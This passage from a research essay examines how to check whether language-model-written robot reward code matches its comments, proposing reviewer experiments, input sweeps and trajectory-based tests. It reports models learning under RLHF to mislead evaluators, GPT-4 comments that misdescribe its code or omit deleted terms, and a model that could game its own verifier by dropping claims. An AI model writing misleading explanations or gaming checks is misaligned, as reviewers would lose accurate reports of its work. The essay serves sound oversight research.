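Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah have directly studied how people understand rewards. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) starts with a robot that tries to infer what a person wants. The person can teach the robot more efficiently if they can see the gaps in its understanding. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compares a broad range of ways to explain a reward in scenarios of varying complexity.

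Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization*, treat an explanation as an abstraction, a simplified version that leaves out some detail. In experiments with people, they linked an explanation's complexity to the reader's workload, and its informativeness to the reader's understanding. Their method looks for abstractions that are informative without being complex. In simplified form, it prefers the explanation with the highest value of

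$$\text{informativeness} - \lambda \times \text{complexity},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to sparing the reader effort.

A summary of a reward function is also an abstraction, and this work gives a good reason to want one. Reading every line of a long function is tiring, and tired reviewers miss things. But a language model's summary can contradict the reward, whereas an abstraction computed from the reward itself can leave things out without contradicting it. A reviewer can read "a penalty for large angular velocities" with almost no effort whether or not it's true, so they couldn't tell from their workload that they had misunderstood the reward.

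*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes an experiment with a real robot arm that had learned an incomplete reward. In one condition, the arm acted on that reward so the user could see it fail. In another, it explained in words which feature of the task it was uncertain about. The user then demonstrated what the arm should do. The researchers tested whether the explanation led to demonstrations that improved the reward more.

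They made sure the explanation always named the right feature. This is a sensible way to measure the value of a good explanation, but it excludes wrong explanations, which matter most for generated reward code. The users also had a different job from people who review reward code. Someone who knows how they want a table cleared can demonstrate it without being able to tell whether a formula rises or falls.

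### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong. They also cite Ajwani and colleagues (2025), who call this effect adversarial helpfulness, meaning that the explanation makes a wrong answer look right. This can lead to automation bias, which is relying too much on automated recommendations.

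How easily an explanation convinces someone may depend on what they know. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which might impress a layperson while a doctor spots the faulty reasoning. Reviewing reward code takes at least two kinds of expertise. A roboticist will know that feet matter when checking for a jump, but may not know that position 54 in an observation list holds the force at a joint. A programmer who looks up position 54 may not know whether that force is useful for detecting a jump.

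They recommend treating explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate, which suits reward code well. They also argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strict here, since an engineer deciding whether to train a robot with the code mainly needs the comments to describe it accurately.

Explanations that help on average can still do serious harm in some cases. The explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested were useful overall but sometimes misled all the models using them to make predictions. A study of human reviewers should therefore report how often an explanation caused a mistake, as well as the average effect.

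People can also misjudge code that they can read. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators 3 to 10 minutes to judge models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training the models on human feedback made them better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong programs rose by about 18 percentage points. The trained models' programs were harder to read, and their wrong programs often passed the tests that the evaluators had written.

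The models were small by today's standards. The study also compared outputs before and after training instead of adding or removing explanations, so it doesn't show how comments affect reviewers. But it weakens the assumption that reviewers would be safe ignoring the comments and reading only the code, at least when they are short of time.

### When an explanation helps to find a fault

Explanations can help reviewers by giving them something to test, as GPT-4's summary does for the fading penalty. Reviewers can also compare explanations of successive versions to see whether something has disappeared. The person training the humanoid could have noticed a dropped penalty this way.

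A reviewer can't tell from a conflict between the text and the code which one is wrong. In the fading penalty, the mistake was probably in the code, but in the humanoid's energy term it was in the comment. A reviewer who always changed the code to match the comment would have fixed the fading penalty but broken the energy term.

The case against is that reviewers may read the explanation instead of the code. Both effects can happen at once, so it helps to separate them. Let $q$ be the chance that a reviewer reads the relevant formula closely, and $d$ the chance that a close reading exposes the fault. The reviewer then finds the fault with probability $qd$. An explanation may raise $d$ while lowering $q$, and it helps overall if

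$$q_{\text{with}}\,d_{\text{with}} > q_{\text{without}}\,d_{\text{without}}.$$

As an invented example, suppose that without an explanation, 90% of reviewers read the formula closely and 30% of those find the fault, so 27% of all reviewers detect it. If an explanation raises the success rate among close readers to 60%, overall detection improves only if more than 45% of reviewers still read the formula closely. If only a third do, detection falls to 20%. A study that measured only how well reviewers understand the explanation could miss this harm.

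Whether the explanations help or mislead also depends on the kind of fault. In PushBlock, where each comment is true of its own line, a reviewer would have to compare the whole function with the task to find the fault. Accurate comments might make the design easier to understand, or they might lead the reviewer to think someone had already checked it.

### An experiment with reward code

An experiment could settle much of this by giving three groups of reviewers the same reward functions, along with the task description and the environment's definitions of its inputs. Most of the functions would be correct and a few would contain a known fault. Only the explanations would differ. Beside the fading penalty, for example, the groups would see:

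| Group | Text beside the penalty |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing, with the term named `r2` |
| Accurate explanation | "Penalises speeds just above 5. The penalty is almost zero by 5.5." |
| Inaccurate explanation | "Penalises speeds above 5, and more strongly the faster the object turns." |

In the group without explanations, the reward term needs a neutral name, because a name like `angular_velocity_penalty` already describes a purpose. The environment's own variables should keep their names, since nobody could check the code without them.

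For the correct functions, the last two groups could receive the same accurate explanations. This would keep false explanations rare, as they may be in practice. If half the explanations were false, reviewers would soon distrust them all, and the experiment would underestimate the harm. Giving a few correct functions false explanations would show whether such explanations lead reviewers to reject correct code or change it needlessly.

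Reviewers should first decide whether to accept each function and say how confident they are. They should then mark any errors, explain what the function is for and predict its output for particular inputs. Asking for predictions first would make everyone study the formula, which would hide the effect the experiment is meant to detect. The software should also record how long each reviewer spends on the code and on the text.

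To test reviewers' predictions about behaviour, the researchers would have to train policies on the functions in advance. They could then show each reviewer videos of two policies and ask which one was trained on the function the reviewer had just read.

The main result would be the rate of false acceptance, the share of faulty functions that reviewers accept. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% without explanations to 55% with inaccurate ones, at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 173 judgements of faulty functions per group if the judgements were independent. If each reviewer sees two faulty functions and $\rho$, the correlation between one person's judgements, is 0.2, that means 104 reviewers per group, or 312 in all. Recruiting that many people who can read reward code would be hard. Some could be students, but the analysis should report their results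 separately. Experience with rewards doesn't guarantee good judgement either, since many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote faulty reward functions.

The results could then show how reliable explanations have to be before they are worth giving to reviewers. Let $b$ be the fall in false acceptance that accurate explanations produce, and $h$ the rise that inaccurate ones produce, both compared with no explanation. If a share $p$ of the explanations beside faulty code are inaccurate, explanations reduce false acceptance overall when

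$$p < \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

If false acceptance is 40% without explanations, 25% with accurate ones and 60% with inaccurate ones, the limit is 15/35, or about 43%.

That limit applies only to explanations of faulty functions, and these explanations may be wrong much more often than others. Suppose a model makes a coding error in 50 of 1,000 functions and always describes the function as if the error weren't there. Its explanations are accurate for 95% of the functions but wrong for all 50 that a reviewer needs to catch.

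## Ways to test a stated purpose against the code

Tests of an explanation range from those that need only the code to those that need dozens of training runs. Which test to use depends on whether the explanation is about a reward term's own value, its effect on the total reward or its effect on the trained policy.

| Method, cheapest first | What it needs | What it can test | A fault it would expose |
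|---|---|---|---|
| Static checks | The code, the previous version and the environment's definitions | Which inputs a term uses, and what changed | A temperature that no formula uses |
| Input sweeps | A way to run the function on invented inputs | The term's own value | A penalty that fades at high speed |
| Checks on recorded attempts | Saved states from earlier training | The term's contribution to the total reward | A posture term that speed outweighs |
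| Retraining without the term | Many training runs | The effect on the trained policy | A jumping penalty that doesn't reduce jumping |

### Static checks

A static check examines code without running it. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of language models for programming, lists syntax errors, type mismatches and undefined variables among the faults static analysers detect. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five ways to score generated code and rates static checking as quick because it needs no test run or reference solution.

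The most useful static check for reward code is probably a list of the variables each term reads, with the environment's definition of each. For the humanoid's jumping penalty, this list would show that the term commented "both feet off the ground" reads the forces at two joints. An ordinary code checker would also report `rotation_temp` as unused.

The code that Sun and colleagues print for a door-unlocking task has similar faults. GPT-4's first version sets weights for an orientation reward and a rotation reward but calculates neither reward, so a checker would flag both weights. In the next version, GPT-4 added a rotation reward with a comment that it is based on "the change in the lock's orientation", but the code reads only the current orientation, and measuring a change takes two readings. GPT-4's next comment did label the line a placeholder. The revision did not affect the robot's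 success, and GPT-4 later removed the term.

A reviewer can check a description of changes with a file comparison tool, which lists every line that differs between two versions of the code. The tool would have shown the two terms that GPT-4 deleted from the humanoid's reward without mentioning them. But it can't show whether a changed number made a term stronger or weaker, because that depends on the formula.

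### Input sweeps

An input sweep runs a reward term on a range of values for one input and holds the others fixed. The reviewer first turns the comment into an assertion, a condition that the computer can test. For the angular-velocity penalty from the transcripts of Ma and colleagues, "penalises speeds above 5" becomes "the penalty never falls as speed rises above 5":

```
speeds = torch.linspace(5.01, 10, 500)
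p = penalty(speeds)
assert (p[1:] >= p[:-1]).all()
assert p[-1] > penalty(torch.tensor(5.0))
```

The first assertion fails on GPT-4's formula because the penalty falls from 0.368 at a speed of 5.1 to 0.000045 at 6. The second assertion rules out a penalty of zero at every speed, which would pass the first. The corrected formula from earlier, $1 - e^{-10(s-5)}$, passes both. Its penalty barely rises at speeds above 6, so a linear penalty such as $0.1(s-5)$ would be better if the engineer wants an object turning at 10 to be penalized much more than one turning at 6.

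Eureka makes sweeps easy to run because its reward functions return each term separately. However, the returned value isn't always the one the code adds to the total, as with `rot_reward` in the catching task, so it is safer to sweep the total reward too.

Some assertions check that two inputs give the same result. For example, an orientation reward should not change when all four numbers of a quaternion change sign, because both quaternions represent the same orientation. Both of GPT-4's orientation terms for the simulated hand fail this test.

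Sweeps can also test a claim about a revision by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. In the last version of the door-unlocking code, GPT-4 described part of the grip reward as a "Flat reward for gripping correctly". When the hand is within 0.05 of the lock, the two versions give:

| Gripper openness reading | Grip reward before | Grip reward after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
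| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The new bonus is a flat 0.5 for having the robot's hand near the lock, whether or not it grips. Sun and colleagues describe this bonus as encouraging the gripper to close, but the same revision halves the reward for closing it, from 1.0 to 0.5. Success still rose significantly after the revision, which also added a reward of 10 for completing the task.

It's best to write the assertion from the comment alone, before looking at the formula. Someone who has already seen the fading exponential might decide that GPT-4 meant to penalise speeds just above 5, and write a test that the code passes. *ReMCTS* (2026) describes a similar precaution in a system that generates ordinary programs. When a task comes without tests, a language model writes four simple assertions from the task description, and the system runs them on each candidate program.

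Models also write faulty tests. *CVeDRL* (2026) distinguishes tests with broken code or invalid inputs from tests that run but expect the wrong output. The reviewer should therefore check a failed assertion before changing the reward. This usually takes less work than checking the reward function, because the assertion is only a line or two.

An assertion can show that the code does what a sentence describes, but not that the sentence describes a sensible goal. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes this point about coding agents in general, describing their tests as covering "only a thin layer of intent". The reviewer should record vague comments such as "encourages stability" as untested, much as ReMCTS treats a missing test as unavailable evidence rather than a failure.

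### Checks on recorded attempts

A sweep can't show whether a term matters relative to the others, because that depends on the states the robot visits. An engineer who has saved those states from earlier training can run the reward function on them without retraining. The simplest check is to count how often each condition applies. In the cube-stacking code from Text2Reward, the count for the 3-point release bonus would apparently be zero. For the fading penalty, counting the steps at speeds between 5 and 5.5 would show whether the penalty could have affected the hand.

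The next step is to measure how much of the variation in total reward comes from each term. If $G_i$ is the weighted sum of term $i$ over an attempt and $G$ is the total reward for that attempt, the term's share is

$$s_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(G_i, G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}.$$

The shares add up to 1. A share can be negative, which means the term tends to be lower in attempts with a higher total. If the three ways of moving in the earlier tray example are treated as equally common attempts of the same length, speed has a share of 1.04 and the tray term has a share of −0.04. A claim that the tray term is the main incentive would fail this test.

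The calculation should use whole attempts instead of single steps, because a constant bonus can still affect the total when attempts can end early. The recordings should include policies that behave differently. If all the attempts come from one trained policy, a small share is weak evidence, because a term such as an energy penalty can hold behaviour steady without varying much itself.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

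Recorded attempts also allow a reviewer to compare the reward function with a person's judgement. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. A person ranks several trajectories (recorded attempts), the reward function ranks them by total reward, and the coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

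$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Their example is a self-driving car. One of the options is a gamble between a safe drive and a crash, which the reward function ranks by its average:

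| Outcome | Total reward | Reward's ranking | Person's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Drives, with a 10% chance of crashing | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The rankings put five of the six pairs in the same order and differ only on whether staying parked is better than risking a crash. There are no ties, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67.

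The result depends heavily on which trajectories the person ranks. If the gamble had a 20% chance of a crash, its average reward would be −2, the reward function would also rank staying parked higher, and the coefficient would be 1. Yet the same reward function would still rank driving higher whenever the chance of a crash was below one in six. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the food-and-water grid world that Booth and colleagues used, results from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200.

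The coefficient was designed for whole reward functions, but a reviewer could adapt it to a comment by ranking attempts on the stated purpose alone. For the comment "keep the tray level", the careful attempt ranks first, the fast but steadier one second and the fast one third. The tray term gives the same order, so its coefficient is 1. The total reward puts the fast but steadier attempt first, the fast one second and the careful one third. This agrees with the comment's ranking on only one of the three pairs, so the coefficient falls to −0.33. By this test, the comment accurately describes the tray term but not the behaviour that earns the highest total reward.

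The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can't test claims about learning speed. Muslimani and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based shaping term leaves the coefficient unchanged if the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states and continue indefinitely. Such a term could make learning much faster or much slower without changing the score.

People seem to find the coefficient useful. In the 2025 study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. One participant wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". The ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it was more reliable than an expert's ranking would usually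 be in practice.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then had 11 practitioners tune eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. The lander touched down on its target in 63% of attempts when they had the coefficient and 20% when they didn't. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because one group had only six people and the other had five. Neither study tested whether the coefficient helps people notice a false comment.

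### Retraining without a term

Claims about the robot's eventual behaviour need training runs with and without the term. Suppose the measure of behaviour varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, a comparison needs about

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each version. If success rates vary by 0.2 between runs, detecting a change of 0.2 takes about 16 runs with the term and 16 without it. Detecting a change of 0.1 takes about 64 of each. For a reward function with five terms, the runs with the full reward can serve every comparison, so testing all five would take 96 runs for the larger change and 384 for the smaller.

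Testing each trained policy many times doesn't replace these runs. In the lunar lander study, the researchers evaluated each reward function on 125 landings, but these came from only five training runs. If training happened to go badly in one run, all 25 of its landings would reflect that.

Removing one reward term at a time can miss the effect of terms that do the same job. If a posture reward and a rule that ends the attempt after a fall are each enough to keep a robot upright, removing only the posture reward won't change whether it stays upright. A change in behaviour shows that the term had some effect, but not that the comment describes its formula correctly.

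A version of this test that needs less training starts from partly trained policies. Wu and colleagues' system, RHYVE, copies a policy at several points in training, continues each copy briefly under a different reward function, and compares the copies' task scores. The same method could compare a reward function with a version that lacks one term. It could test whether the humanoid's posture term helps early in training, when it supplies most of the reward, and stops mattering later.

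Early comparisons would be the hardest to trust. Wu and colleagues found that rankings of reward functions were unreliable while the policy was still weak, because it hadn't reached the states where the functions differ. A short run may also end before some effects appear.

### What recent systems check

Several systems already review reward functions automatically, but they were built to find rewards that train better policies.

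| System | What it checks | Training needed for the check |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | Whether successful attempts earn more per step than failures | None, once it has recorded attempts |
| CoUR | How closely a term resembles other reward code | None |
| RHYVE | Task score after a short period of training | Short runs from shared starting points |
| Reward Design Agent | Whether videos show the robot doing each subtask | A full run for each candidate |

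CARD's pass mark for this comparison was 0.8 in the experiments. Sun and colleagues compare average reward per step because failed attempts last longer and so have more time to collect reward. Averaging per step also hides reward flooding. In the earlier key-and-door example, without discounting, wandering collects more total reward than finishing (9.60 against 1.54) but less per step (0.015 against 0.039), so CARD would accept a function that encourages the agent to wander.

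CARD's rewards still roughly matched or outperformed expert-written ones on 10 of 12 simulated robot tasks. CARD used about 14,000 tokens of language-model text per task, compared with Eureka's 663,000. However, its check does not cover the comments in the code.

CoUR, the system by Mo, gives each reward term an uncertainty score,

$$U = 1 - \max(S_{\text{text}}, S_{\text{semantic}}),$$

where the two $S$ values measure how similar the term is to other reward code in its characters and in its apparent meaning. A language model then rewrites the terms with high scores. This could miss a familiar-looking mistake. The faulty penalty `torch.exp(-10 * (s - 5))` differs from the corrected one only by the missing `1 - ` at the start, which makes the two about 86% similar by a common measure of text similarity. If the corrected version were in the comparison set, the faulty one would have an uncertainty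 of at most 0.14.

CoUR tunes each term separately, which comes closer to testing a stated purpose because it measures the behaviour that the term targets. But the tuning is designed to find the best settings, not to check whether the description is true. It could even fix the fading penalty by accident. If the coefficient were near zero instead of 10, the penalty would be close to 1 at every speed above 5, and GPT-4's summary would become roughly correct without anyone noticing the original mistake. Mo reports no test of the explanations.

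RHYVE treats each generated reward function as a hypothesis that the function will improve the policy, not that its comments are true. Starting with an easier reward and then switching raised average peak success from 0.21 to 0.64 with one set of model-written rewards, but only from 0.15 to 0.21 with another. Extra computation may explain part of the gain in the main drawer-opening experiment. When Wu and colleagues gave the single-reward runs the same additional training, those runs' average peak success rose to 0.339, close to the 0.389 from switching, although their final success remained much lower.

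The Reward Design Agent's video review could be adapted to test comments. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a humanoid had to push a package with both hands but leaned on it with its body instead. GPT-5 detected this in the video and cited the low values of the hand-contact term. It then changed the code so that the robot earned reward for moving the package only if both hands touched it. If the hand-contact term had been high while the hands were visibly off the package, the term's name would have been wrong.

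In an experiment on two tasks, adding the video analysis to a version of Eureka raised the instruction-following score from 0.35 to 0.82. But the system needs full training for every candidate, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the model judges fine visual detail imperfectly. They measured whether robots followed instructions and did not test whether the comments matched the code.

### A second language model as reviewer

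A second language model could read the comments and formulas much faster than a person can, but the comments may mislead it too. For example, it may accept "a penalty for large angular velocities" without working out the exponential in the formula. *The Verification Horizon* describes language-model judges as scalable but open to exploitation as the models they judge improve.

One way to measure this trust is to give the reviewer the same function with correct comments, false comments and no comments, and ask questions that have definite answers. For the fading penalty, the question could be whether the code subtracts more at a speed of 5.1 or 6. If the reviewer answers 95% of the questions correctly without comments and 75% with false ones, the false comments lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. As in the experiment with human reviewers, the version without comments needs neutral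 names for the reward terms and temperatures.

A reviewer that sees only uncommented code has no stated purpose to test, so it is better to show it the comments in a second step. The reviewer first describes the uncommented code and predicts its output for a few inputs, and a script checks those predictions by running the function. The reviewer then reads the original comments and looks for conflicts with the code. If it described the penalty as applying mainly to speeds just above 5, the conflict with GPT-4's summary would be obvious.

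Two models may make the same mathematical mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a test that runs the code.

### When the model checks its own reasons

The model that writes the reward could also run the tests itself. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied the risks of this in a different task, where a language model designs systems that make predictions from data. The model gives reasons for its choices, such as that a certain feature is important. A verifier contradicts each claim, for example by removing the feature and retraining, and measures how much accuracy drops. In its basic form, the score for $n$ claims is

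$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\; Q - Q_{\neg i}),$$

where $Q$ is the accuracy of the original design and $Q_{\neg i}$ the accuracy after contradicting claim $i$.

For reward code, contradicting a claim would mean removing or changing a term and retraining. This score would have two serious weaknesses. It would credit GPT-4's false description of the fading penalty if removing the penalty hurt performance. And because the formula replaces negative values with zero, a term that hurts the robot's performance would score the same as one that has no effect.

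The researchers describe four ways such a verifier can fail. It may return no usable result, or it may influence the search too little to show whether the model would exploit it. The model may also raise its average score by making fewer claims. If four of eight claims pass with equal scores and the model drops the other four, its average doubles, though its design is unchanged. A model that can consult the verifier before it answers may also keep only the claims that pass.

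The search did not appear to lead the model to make fewer claims, even when the score had a large weight. But the feedback didn't include the number of claims and the searches were short, so the model had little chance to discover that making fewer claims could raise its score. When told how the scoring worked and asked to make fewer claims, the model made 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six datasets.

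Access to the verifier had a more worrying effect on a credit-scoring dataset. The share of tested claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, but the score on separate data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. The way the verifier scores small designs may partly explain the fall, and each comparison used only three runs. Lee, Kim and Park call their evidence preliminary.

A model that writes reward code could run sweeps before it finishes its comments, which would probably remove many simple errors. The reviewer should hold back some inputs and recorded attempts from the model. The reviewer should also count the claims, not just the failures, because otherwise a model could pass every test by deleting its most informative comments.

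### A procedure for a human reviewer

Someone with an hour and a computer could check a typical reward function in this order:

1. Run a code checker, compare the function with its previous version, and look up every environment variable it reads.
2. Copy out the comments without the formulas, write an assertion for each specific claim, and mark the vague ones as untested.
3. Run the assertions over the full range of each input, including negative values and both sides of every threshold.
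4. Run the function on varied recorded attempts. Count how often each condition applies, measure each term's share of the variation, and compare the total reward for doing the task with the total for standing still, going in circles or ending the attempt early.
5. Retrain without a term only if a decision depends on a claim about the robot's behaviour.

The first three steps would catch most of the errors in GPT-4's published code, including the fading penalty and the unused temperature. The reviewer would also need the robot's definition file to catch the terms that apparently read the humanoid's waist joints instead of its legs.

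The procedure would also miss an exploit that nobody thought to record, such as throwing a package when the task is to push it, and it would not reveal why the model wrote a term. If the comments and the code leave out the same part of the task, as they apparently do for the second block in PushBlock, every assertion will pass. To find that omission, the reviewer has to compare the reward function with the task description.
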